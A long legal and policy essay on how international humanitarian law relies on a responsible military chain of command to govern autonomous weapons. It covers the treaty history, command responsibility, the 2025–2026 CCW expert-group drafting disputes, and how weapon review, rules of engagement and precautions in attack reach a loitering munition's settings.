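# Operators of Autonomous Weapons in the Military Chain of Command: Legal Compliance and Accountability

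## What a responsible chain of command is and who handles an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Armed forces already have such weapons, some of them decades old. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought and which soldiers more often call the law of armed conflict, contains almost nothing written specifically for them. But to count as an armed force under IHL, a body of fighters must have a "responsible command", meaning a hierarchy able to enforce IHL on its members through orders, training, supervision and punishment. Governments now rely on the same hierarchy to control autonomous weapons. The reasoning is that the people who prepare, launch, watch and stop these weapons usually hold a military rank, so the law can govern the weapons' use through them. Lawyers,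 officers and governments disagree about how far that reasoning holds.

### The rules on attacks and the weapons themselves

Anyone who plans or carries out an attack must follow three rules. Distinction requires them to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if they should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require planners and commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. None of these rules can be applied by measurement alone. For example, a truck carrying shells to the front is a lawful target but may stop being one once a family is using it to flee, and no formula determines how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would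 justify.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, describes how autonomous weapons work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of armoured vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore chooses a kind of target, a place and a period, but does not know which object the weapon will hit or exactly when. This description does not require machine learning, and it covers even landmines. It excludes both missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked and software that only recommends targets to an officer.

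The standard example of an autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, which defends American warships against incoming missiles. Geoffrey Corn (2016), a former US Army legal adviser, compared it with the anti-personnel mine in *Autonomous weapons systems*. Neither can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, yet most states have banned the mine, while the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. Corn attributed the difference to where each one operates, since almost nothing except an attacking missile flies low and very fast at a warship on the open sea. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find a match, also fit the definition, but they are a harder case because they can search over land where people live. According to the ICRC, forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with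 a person watching who can intervene, though it also sees these limits loosening.

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on borderline cases. The definition in the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adopts, expressly includes weapons that a person can override, so the presence of a supervisor does not take a weapon out of the category. The wording that government experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026 covers weapons and technological components "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that this phrase is difficult to apply to a network of sensors and launchers. One node may find the target, another confirm it and a third strike, and the combination may change from one engagement to the next. Nobody can then say in advance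 exactly which equipment makes up the weapon. It may also be unclear who is operating it, since a radar technician in a neighbouring unit may be helping to do so without knowing it.

### Responsible command in the treaties

The requirement of a responsible command predates autonomous weapons. Delegates at Brussels in 1874 included it in a declaration that never came into force. States first made it binding in the regulations annexed to the Second Hague Convention of 1899, and repeated it in those annexed to the Fourth, the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* of 1907. Article 1 of the regulations extends the rights and duties of war beyond regular armies to militias and volunteer corps that meet four conditions. They must have a commander who is responsible for his subordinates, wear a fixed emblem recognisable at a distance, carry their arms openly, and follow the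 laws and customs of war in their operations.

Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 includes the four conditions in its definition of a prisoner of war and applies them to militias, volunteer corps and organised resistance movements that belong to a party to the conflict. A captor may hold a prisoner of war in a camp until the fighting ends but may not try him merely for having fought. A captured fighter who falls outside the definition lacks this protection and may be tried for murder.

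Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers wars between states, put regular and irregular forces under one definition. Under Article 43, a party's armed forces consist of all organised forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". They must also have an internal disciplinary system that enforces compliance with the law of armed conflict. The 1907 Hague text makes the commander responsible for his subordinates. The Protocol also makes the command responsible to the state or other party it fights for, and it specifies discipline as the means of enforcement. The condition applies to the organisation, so a soldier who commits a war crime generally remains a combatant, and a court can try him for the crime.

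In civil wars, responsible command is instead a condition for applying Additional Protocol II, also of 1977. Under Article 1, the rebels must be organised "under responsible command" and hold enough territory to carry out sustained operations and implement the Protocol. Without responsible command, nobody on the rebel side could enforce the rules. The Protocol does not give rebels a right to fight.

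### Why states insisted on a hierarchy

Part of the reason is that a commander can restrain troops before they commit violations, whereas courts are far from the battlefield and usually act only afterwards. The US Supreme Court relied on this in 1946, in the case of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. Chief Justice Stone reasoned that troops left unrestrained by a commander will almost certainly commit the violations that the law of war exists to prevent, and that the law therefore presupposes that commanders control their troops.

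Corn (2014), in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command*, links the requirement of responsible command to the combatant's privilege to kill lawfully. States were willing to grant that privilege only to someone acting as the agent of a higher authority, which was expected to keep the agent's conduct within the law. Obedience alone is not enough. The Japanese troops who took Nanking and the German units that murdered prisoners were obedient and effective in battle, but on Corn's account they were not under responsible command as IHL uses the term, because their discipline did not include respect for legal limits. Corn adds that lawful conduct nearly always brings strategic benefits. This is a broad historical generalisation, to which Corn admits exceptions, and the legal argument does not depend on it.

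The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* lists what commanders must do under Articles 86 and 87 of Protocol I and the matching customary rules. They must make sure their subordinates know the law, and they must prevent breaches, investigate suspected ones, and punish or report those who commit them. Much of this work concerns conduct too minor for any war crimes court, such as a skipped check or a careless log entry.

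### Responsible command and command responsibility

Responsible command, the set of preventive duties just described, is different from command responsibility, which is a superior's criminal liability for having failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* describes such a superior as failing "by doing nothing".

In a battalion that operates loitering munitions, a commander exercises responsible command by making sure before a mission that the crews have trained on the current software, forbidding launches within two kilometres of a town, and afterwards reprimanding a sergeant who skipped the final check of the search area. This is responsible command even though no one has died unlawfully and no court will hear of it. If the sergeant deliberately sends a munition against a column of refugees, the sergeant is guilty of a war crime.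 If the commander learns of the attack and does nothing, and the sergeant does it again, the commander may also be guilty for failing to act, provided a prosecutor can prove the elements of that form of liability.

In its *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the requirement of responsible command in civil wars brings with it criminal liability for commanders. Officers charged over crimes in the Bosnian war had argued that it did not. The judges accepted that the two concepts differ, since one concerns the duties of command and the other concerns liability for breaching them. But they reasoned that an organised military force cannot exist without responsible command, and that criminal liability is the most effective way for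 international criminal law to enforce it.

Command responsibility depends on responsible command, but a commander can breach the duties of responsible command without any subordinate committing a crime, in which case command responsibility does not arise. This matters for autonomous weapons because a malfunction or an honest misjudgement can kill civilians without anyone committing a war crime.

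### The people around the weapon

Here, "handler" means anyone who sets up, activates, monitors or stops an autonomous weapon. Official texts usually say "operator", which suggests one person at a console, but a different person may do each job. A commander is anyone with authority over handlers or other subordinates, from a general to the leader of a small crew. Other people influence how the weapon is used without handling it or commanding anyone who does.

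| Person | What that person settles | Place in the military hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Political authority | Whether to go to war, whether to buy the weapon, the broadest limits on force | At the top in most states, but usually a civilian outside military discipline |
| Force commander | Where units may use the weapon and who may authorise it | Inside |
| Planner | Target types, search area, timing, estimate of civilian harm | Inside, as a staff officer, often with a legal adviser |
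| Tactical commander | Whether to use the weapon in this attack | Inside |
| Handler | Settings, activation, monitoring, stopping | Normally inside; sometimes a contractor or a civilian official |
| Maintainer | State of sensors, software version, repairs | Either a uniformed technician or a company employee |
| Supplier | Design, target profiles, training data, testing | Outside, linked by contract |

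The boundary of the hierarchy is less clear than the last column suggests. Commanders' duties under Protocol I extend to "other persons under their control", which can include a contractor who services munitions on a base. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law records that international tribunals have also treated civilians as superiors when those civilians had effective authority over the perpetrators.

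Corn argued that a commander continually shapes soldiers' judgement through unit training and example, but cannot do this with a truly autonomous weapon, by which Corn meant one with something like human reasoning. The nearest human comparison is a replacement soldier whom the commander must send into combat straight from basic training, though even that soldier begins to absorb the unit's habits on arrival. Corn concluded that legal compliance would therefore be decided mainly during procurement, by the managers, developers and legal advisers who settle what the weapon can do before any field commander sees it.

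This argument goes too far for the weapons now in service. The officer who uses a loitering munition still decides where it searches, for how long and for what, and those choices may well determine whether any civilian comes within its reach. The ICRC therefore leaves commanders and other users responsible for assessing in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active. But Corn has identified a real weakness, because that assessment is only as good as the commander's knowledge of the target profile, and the people who wrote the profile may be company employees outside the military chain of command.

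### The central claim

The most ambitious argument for relying on the chain of command starts from the premise that IHL binds people. An autonomous weapon can no more obey or break the rule of proportionality than an artillery shell can. The law therefore governs the conduct of the people around the weapon. On this view, a force uses an autonomous weapon lawfully when everyone who shapes its use acts under orders, is properly trained and supervised, and can be punished.

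Commanders have never been certain what their soldiers will do, because soldiers, like autonomous weapons, choose targets out of their superiors' sight. Corn observes that the law accepts soldiers despite this uncertainty because responsible command makes lawful conduct likely enough. Command has also always worked at a distance. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that command can secure responsibility for a weapon without constant direct control, provided that people do the slow deliberating beforehand and issue an explicit directive that limits the weapon's actions.

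Taken literally, however, the claim is too strong. A well-drilled crew under an excellent commander can still launch a weapon whose target profile also happens to match ambulances. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that lawful use presupposes an ability to foresee the weapon's effects, to limit them in operation, and to trace them back to people. Good order among the crew guarantees none of these. For the claim to be true, all of the following links have to hold:

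1. For every judgement that the rules on attacks require, some identifiable person makes it.
2. That person belongs to the hierarchy, or someone in the hierarchy has real control over him or her.
3. The people who choose and use the weapon understand it well enough to foresee what it will do in the place where they mean to use it.
4. The legal limits in an order reach the weapon as mission parameters (target types, area, duration and number of engagements for one use), and the weapon stays within them.
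5. Where the plan counts on a handler to step in, the handler can see what is happening, grasp it and stop the weapon in time.
6. News of what the weapon actually did travels back up to someone with the authority to act on it.
7. That person investigates, corrects the fault, and disciplines or prosecutes whoever was to blame.

Governments disagree about what item 1 requires. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL. Under the first, the law regulates only effects, so a force may divide the work between people and machines however it likes, provided the expected and actual results are lawful. A machine could then make some of the judgements in item 1, and the chain of command would answer only for the outcome. Under the second reading, which the ICRC holds, the law also requires humans to do the evaluating, so a strike that hits only lawful targets could still be unlawful if nobody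 had judged beforehand that it would do so. Boulanin and colleagues found that even those who want a human judgement had not settled whether the decision to use the weapon belongs to one person or several, or how several people's contributions would combine into a single decision.

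## How the chain of command entered the international texts on autonomous weapons

Governments have debated autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW expert group) does the detailed drafting. The chain of command entered the group's texts as a way to ensure that someone is accountable for a weapon. By the time the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, states were also relying on the chain of command to keep the weapon under human control, and they disagreed about whether it was enough to do so alone.

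### Guiding principle (d)

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, nearly all of which the expert group had drafted the year before. Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon system in accordance with applicable international law, including by operating the system "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

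The phrase echoes the "responsible command" of Additional Protocol I, but the Protocol's condition applies to the armed force as a whole, while principle (d) applies to the operation of a weapon system. A state therefore has to be able to identify who commands the operators of each system. The principle also covers development, much of which happens outside any military hierarchy.

In its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, found some use in principle (d) because it implies that any gap in accountability would result from how people organise themselves, not from the technology itself. But a commander can be accountable because of rank without being reasonably responsible for what happened. Suppose a captain, on orders, releases a munition that will search a whole valley for ten hours. The captain answers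 for the launch, although the harm may follow from a superior's decision to let the weapon search so widely and for so long. Article 36 feared that armed forces would come to spread responsibility and accountability so widely that no one held either. Principle (d) does not prevent this, because it sets no limit on what a chain of command may authorise.

The group's 2019 report already used the phrase "chain of command" in a second way. According to the machine-made transcript of the group's session on 1 September 2026, published by the United Nations as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegation recalled the report's conclusion that people must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command. In this use, the chain of command is a means of getting the law applied during an attack, before any question of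 accountability arises.

In 2023 the United States and several allies, including the United Kingdom, submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on existing IHL. Later that year the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The American delegation kept to this approach throughout the talks that followed, and in the last week it was still asking that each measure be clearly linked to a rule of IHL.

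### Two purposes in the December 2025 draft

The Chair of the group (GGE on LAWS), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that changed as delegations commented. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of 18 December 2025, mentions the chain of command in two places, for two different purposes. Delegations had agreed to this version only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

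The third part of the text, which delegates called Box III, starts from the need for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within the law. Paragraph 7 lists measures that states "should" take to ensure such judgement and control. The first, 7A, is to operate the weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control". Under 7A, a human has to assess the legal obligations, particularly in relation to the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and states have to give due regard to ethics. The remaining measures concern the weapon and its mission, such as limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time.

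Box V deals with accountability. Its paragraph 2 provides that states "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of autonomous weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

For the purpose of box III, the chain of command must bring the legal question, before and during an attack, to someone with the authority and knowledge to answer it, and carry the answer down to the handler. For the purpose of box V, it must afterwards connect a strike to the individuals who ordered, prepared and launched it, and to superiors who can punish them. A force can achieve one without the other. In a coastal battery armed with loitering munitions, for example, a colonel might sign every launch order although neither the colonel nor the staff know which vehicles the target profile will match. Investigators would know whom to question, but nobody would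 have made the judgement that the law requires. In another battery, a well-informed staff might set sensible limits, which three shifts of handlers then adjust without logging the changes. People would have exercised judgement, but an investigator could not establish whose judgement sent the munition over a village.

The verbs differ because states disagree about existing law. Israel and Australia, among others, regard human judgement and control as a means of complying with IHL, not as a rule of IHL, so they would accept the measures in box III only as recommendations. Individual responsibility for war crimes is well established, which made "must" easier to defend in box V.

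Even so, several delegations tried to soften that paragraph on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey accepted that individuals can be criminally responsible under customary law, but considered it unsettled how this applies when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. It proposed that states "should ensure" individual accountability, or at most "must uphold" it. Canada objected that a duty to ensure accountability might require states to guarantee a result, when their obligation is to have working institutions that can investigate and prosecute. Russia wanted to tie accountability expressly to the employment of the weapon. Norway insisted on keeping "must" because it considered the whole purpose of the paragraph to be preventing an accountability gap as machines take over tasks from people.

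Canada's point is the strongest of these, since no state can promise that every investigation will find someone to blame. Chile supported the chain of command as a safeguard but cautioned against confusing it with the rules on individual liability or discipline.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

In early August 2026 the Chair proposed reordering the central phrase to read "control and human judgement". In that wording, "human" described only the judgement.

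Israel had opposed the old word order because pairing the two words under "human" suggested that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom supported the change because states control their armed forces and equipment through many arrangements besides direct human action, and a text focused on one person's responsibility at one moment would miss them. It still insisted on human judgement in applying the law, and wanted the text to explain that measures of control exist to put such judgements into effect.

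Pakistan replied that control measures are just as human as judgements, because people set the search area, the duration and the target profile. It argued that leaving "human" off "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also wanted judgement to come first, because people have to work out what the law requires before they can constrain a weapon to comply with it. China also preferred this earlier order, although it treated judgement as one part of human control. Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the session of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), recommended linking "human" to both words.

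The Chair's ordering prevailed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the session a week later in which the Chair presented the adopted report and described it as containing a requirement of control and human judgement, and an explanation of how people exercise them. The explanation matters to those who lost the argument over the ordering. The August proposal had included a sentence saying that human beings exercise control, directly or indirectly. Norway and Bulgaria had been willing to accept the new ordering if the surrounding paragraphs kept the human role clear, and on 3 September the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots judged that the latest draft still treated control as exercised by people.

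The two references to the chain of command were also inconsistent. According to the United Nations transcript, an observer from Nottingham University pointed out on 3 September that the accountability paragraph referred to a chain of "human" command and control, while the control measure left out the word "human". The December 2025 version already had this difference. It changes little in ordinary military usage, because only people hold command. But "command and control" is also the usual name for the networks and software that carry orders, and a state that wanted to automate more of that work would find the wording without "human" more convenient.

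No delegation objected to the accountability paragraph that afternoon, and the Chair took it as generally agreed. The paragraphs on control went to informal talks the same evening. Delegations were still changing the text the next day, and Austria later complained that a few had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. The draft of 3 September is therefore a good guide to the adopted wording, but the two may differ.

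### People in the chain and people in control

One of the week's smallest amendments concerned who needs training. The December 2025 text specified "those in the responsible chain of command and human operators". A later draft merged the two groups into those in the responsible chain of command and control of the weapons. The Chair then proposed inserting "in" before "control", so that the phrase would refer to those in the chain of command and in control of the weapons.

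The Chair called the change stylistic but gave a substantive reason for it on 2 September, saying that the people who exercise control over a system may not be those in the wider chain of command and that the text should cover both. A brigade commander needs to know where a loitering munition can reliably tell a tank from a tractor. The handler needs to know that too, as well as how to enter the search area correctly and what to do when the data link fails. Instructions addressed only to the military hierarchy might never reach a handler who is a contractor.

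Israel asked the Chair to take the word back out, arguing that it split an accepted military term and might reopen the wider dispute about human control in a paragraph that was only about training. The objection is fair as a point of drafting, because "in control of" can suggest continuous control, which nobody has over an autonomous weapon after launch. The older reference to "human operators" would have covered the same people without suggesting this.

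Belgium noticed the same problem in another measure, which allowed significant changes to a weapon's mission parameters if a human made or authorised them. Under that wording, the human could be anyone, including someone outside the chain of command. An employee of the manufacturer, for example, could approve a change that the system had suggested, even if it altered limits set by a commander. Belgium therefore wanted the measure to specify a human operating the system.

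Choices made by people in the chain of command also help determine which weapons the text covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded an understanding on 4 September that "specific group of targets", a phrase in the description of an autonomous weapon, means a group that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have selected themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that is given only a class of targets and selects objects within it is still an autonomous weapon. So a commander who sends a missile against one identified column is using it outside the text's scope, although IHL still governs the attack.

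### Whether a chain of command is enough

Governments disagreed about what the lawful use of an autonomous weapon requires besides a good chain of command, and about who decides. None argued that a good chain of command is enough.

The United States preferred to mention the chain of command only under accountability, but would accept it among the control measures if the text explained that armed forces use it to apply the rules on attacks. The delegation considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It considered others, such as monitoring or deactivating the weapon, necessary only where feasible. It also wanted the assessment listed separately, because having a chain of command does not ensure that anyone has assessed the weapon's effects.

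Israel wanted fewer requirements. It regarded the whole list as examples of practical tools, to be used where appropriate, and opposed a clause requiring people to determine that an attack's anticipated effects would comply with IHL. In its view, the law requires a lawful outcome but does not prescribe who must make which decision. Russia called human control an important means of complying with IHL but held that each state should choose its forms and methods, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also tried to delete the paragraph on internal investigations, which it considered interference in domestic affairs. If both positions prevailed, each state would decide for itself what its chain of command had to do and whether anyone should investigate when it failed.

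The ICRC argued that existing IHL already requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. It did not ask for direct control over the weapon either. An order can provide the required control only if the weapon is limited enough for its effects to be foreseeable, so the ICRC treated the measures on target types, area, duration and deactivation as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details could vary. It also wanted the weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which remain military objectives wherever the weapon finds them. An object that is military only because of its use, such as a farmhouse occupied by soldiers in the morning, may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the Chair's August proposal had dropped.

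Human Rights Watch similarly wanted to keep oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human could assess legal and ethical questions, but only alongside operational limits, human authority over changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Stop Killer Robots objected to a new qualification, "as feasible", in the neighbouring paragraph, and feared that states would pick and choose from the revised list. That fear is reasonable, because every regular army already has a chain of command, so this would be the easiest measure to choose if the measures were optional.

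Delegations disagreed most sharply over what people must still be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgements throughout the weapon's operation, however they exercise control. Singapore answered that this would mean constant human control and so contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no one can abort the attack.

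Norway read the Irish wording more narrowly. If the law requires a fresh judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then, and the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I can require such reassessment when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished between care and capacity. A commander can take every care when authorising a launch and still be unable to restrain the weapon afterwards. If the law requires only care, that commander has met the requirement, whatever the weapon could do.

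Singapore's example shows that intervention cannot be a condition for every autonomous weapon, but it does not settle the case of a munition that searches inhabited land for hours, during which a family may drive into the area. In that case, the chain of command can act on new information only if an order can still reach the weapon. Otherwise the commander has to set limits at the outset tight enough to make a later order unnecessary. The United States moved some way towards Ireland's position by proposing measures, to the extent feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. How much the proposal adds depends on who judges feasibility, and on whether a state may buy a weapon without a data link and then argue that recall was not feasible.

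### The 2026 Review Conference and the legal force of the text

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Several states regretted cuts to the text, above all the removal of a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The report recommended that the parties to the CCW, at their Review Conference in November, consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue.

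Many states supported going further. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), by August more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year.

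The conference ended early on 21 November, after an all-night session, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. The parties did agree that states should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but left the expert group to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The group will continue drafting until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

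The September text is therefore not binding in itself. Existing law that it repeats, such as the prohibition on attacking civilians, still binds states. Any protocol the group produces will bind only the states that consent to it.

A lawyer might still cite the text as evidence of how governments understand their present duties, and Turkey tried to prevent that. Just before the adoption, it stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that accepting the wording does not mean recognising it as customary law. It added that control and human judgement are not a new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Parties must already keep their forces under a responsible command, but they have not agreed whether that command must also be able to control what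 an autonomous weapon does after launch.

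## How legal duties and orders pass down to the weapon

Additional Protocol I divides the legal duties behind an attack among many people, some of whom finish their part years before it. Under Article 36, a state has to review a new weapon before fielding it. Article 57 covers planning, launching and stopping attacks. Article 87 makes commanders at every level responsible for preventing breaches by the people under them. The weapon itself receives only a target profile and a set of limits, so people have to express any legal requirements for its behaviour in that form.

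In a hypothetical example of this division, a brigade commander wants to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge before dark. The brigade has loitering munitions that can search 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches their profile of an armoured vehicle. Civilians still drive through the area.

| Person | Decision | Information needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
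| Weapon reviewer | Whether anyone can use the munition lawfully, and under what conditions | Target profile, sensor performance, test results | Before the state adopts it, and again after any change to how it selects targets |
| Author of the rules of engagement | Who may activate it, where and against what | The review's conditions, government policy | Before the operation |
| Planner | Search area, duration, target types, number of strikes | Civilian traffic, enemy positions, weather, error rates | Before the commander decides |
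| Tactical commander | Whether to attack, and whether to use this weapon | The planner's assessment, the alternatives | Before activation |
| Handler at launch | Whether the settings match the order, and whether the situation has changed | The order, the latest reports | At activation |
| Handler or commander on watch | Whether to cancel or suspend | Sensor feed, reports from other units | Before the munition can no longer abort |

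### Review before fielding

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer assesses the weapon's normal or expected uses rather than its use in a particular mission. The most serious finding is that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, which means that nobody could direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC considers an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because the user would not know what it would hit.

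To review the brigade's munition, a lawyer would need to know which features the profile uses to identify an armoured vehicle, how well the sensors detect them in rain or at dusk, how often the software confuses a tank with a combine harvester, and how accurately the munition hits its selected target. The lawyer might then approve it only for daylight and open country. If the supplier later sends software that changes how the munition selects targets, the state has to review it again. The ICRC applies the same rule when machine learning causes the change, but the rule would be very hard to follow if the weapon kept learning in flight.

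Corn argues that a useful review depends on the armed forces first stating the weapon's "task and purpose", as they do when giving orders to a unit. The purpose should be specific enough for the reviewer to test, such as suppressing enemy air defences rather than "attack ground forces". Corn also notes that few states have a robust review programme, perhaps because buyers assume that the producing state has already reviewed the weapon. That assumption is risky for autonomous weapons, because a munition that performed well in its maker's desert trials may perform differently over a buyer's farmland.

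The reviewer also cannot compare the test results with a legal standard, because IHL does not expressly set a required level of reliability or a maximum failure rate, as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

### Rules of engagement and Article 87

Rules of engagement are orders from a government or a senior headquarters on when, where and against what its forces may use force. They may be stricter than IHL but cannot permit what IHL forbids. For the loitering munition, they might reserve activation to battalion commanders, limit the size of the search area, or require a working data link within five kilometres of a village. They can also carry the reviewer's conditions to the field. If the review approved the munition only for daylight and nobody put that into the rules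 or the user manual, a planner could schedule a night mission in good faith.

Article 87 sets out commanders' duties to prevent breaches, teach the law, and punish or report offenders. The duty to teach varies with the commander's level of responsibility. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to stop them.

Teaching the law to handlers of autonomous weapons has to include some technical knowledge. A handler who can recite the rule of distinction but does not know that the munition misidentifies tractors as tanks cannot apply the rule. A general would meet the duty through the training programme, a battalion commander by checking that the crews had completed it on the current software, and a platoon leader by stopping a handler who was about to enter the wrong area.

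Article 87 concerns breaches by people. If a faulty munition starts striking tractors, the commander's subordinates may not have committed any breach, but Article 57 still requires that the attack be stopped. Once a commander knows of the fault, further launches would probably violate Article 57, and Article 87 then requires the commander to prevent them.

### Who plans or decides when the machine selects the target

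Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, spare civilians and refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must take all "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given the circumstances and both humanitarian and military considerations.

Although the munition selects the individual tank, the ICRC does not regard its software as the decision-maker, because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. In the invented mission, the planner who draws the search area and the commander who approves it both clearly fall under Article 57. A handler who only enters the ordered settings may not, but one who is free to choose when or whether to launch makes part of the decision.

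Bruun and colleagues drew on a Stockholm workshop of 27 legal experts, who agreed that several people may hold the duty to take precautions in the same attack. The United States has said that the commander who controls the necessary resources might decide whether a precaution is feasible, while a separate unit carries it out, for example by delivering a warning. Sharing the work is normal, but it becomes dangerous if the planner assumes that the handler will check for civilian traffic and the handler assumes that the planner already has.

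The engineer who wrote the target profile is a harder case. Participants generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack does not, on its face, cover development. Some still thought that states must design weapons so that users can cancel an attack, while others regarded a built-in fail-safe as only a feature for the commander to consider when choosing a weapon. The engineer usually knows nothing about any particular attack, so it is hard to describe designing the profile as "planning" one. But a technician who adjusts the profile for tomorrow's mission is helping to plan that mission, even if employed by the supplier.

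The workshop listed six things that a user should know:

- which categories of people or objects the weapon could strike in the area and period of use
- what will influence whether and when it strikes
- which environmental conditions could affect it
- how and when the user can interact with it
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of malfunction and of misidentification

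Several participants thought the law could not require deep knowledge of the programming. The ICRC expects users to understand at least how the sensors work and how the weapon will react to darkness, weather, false signals and other enemy countermeasures.

Autonomy also changes what a planner can verify. An artillery officer in doubt about a vehicle can ask for another look at it. The brigade's planner does not know which vehicles the munitions will find, so they can verify only the target profile, the area and the traffic likely to pass through it. This is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An army truck and a farmer's truck may look the same to the sensors, so a planner using a profile that covers trucks would have to guess who will be driving them.

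Proportionality is similarly hard to assess, because the value of destroying a tank depends on where it is and what it is doing. The ICRC accepts that a commander may judge strikes on several radars in light of the whole attack if they are part of one effort against an air-defence system. Unrelated strikes need separate justification. Destroying the tanks on the road to the bridge serves a single purpose, but the munitions may also strike an armoured vehicle in a repair yard. Destroying that vehicle would contribute little to holding the bridge and might kill the mechanics' families next door.

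### When the attack begins and ends

Many of these rules apply to "an attack", and each new attack requires a new legal assessment. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but this does not settle whether a two-hour search counts as one attack, several attacks, or no attack until a munition explodes.

The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but holds that all these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. It reasons that people must make the legal assessment, and that they can do so only before activation because the weapon acts without them afterwards. In support, it cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks when someone lays a mine, not when a vehicle sets it off. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States considers that activation alone might not be an attack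 and that a single firing might be only part of one. Some workshop participants held that every shot is an attack.

Suppose the munitions hit five tanks. On the ICRC's reading, there were five attacks, all beginning at launch. On the American reading, there may have been one attack, which perhaps began later. If instead each shot is a separate attack that begins only when the munition fires, each needed an assessment at a moment nobody could predict. The ICRC's reading oddly allows an attack to begin before anyone knows whether there will be a target, but it places the assessment at launch, when someone can make it. The American reading gives the commander more room to weigh civilian harm against the advantage of the whole operation, but without some outer limit it would justify almost any single strike.

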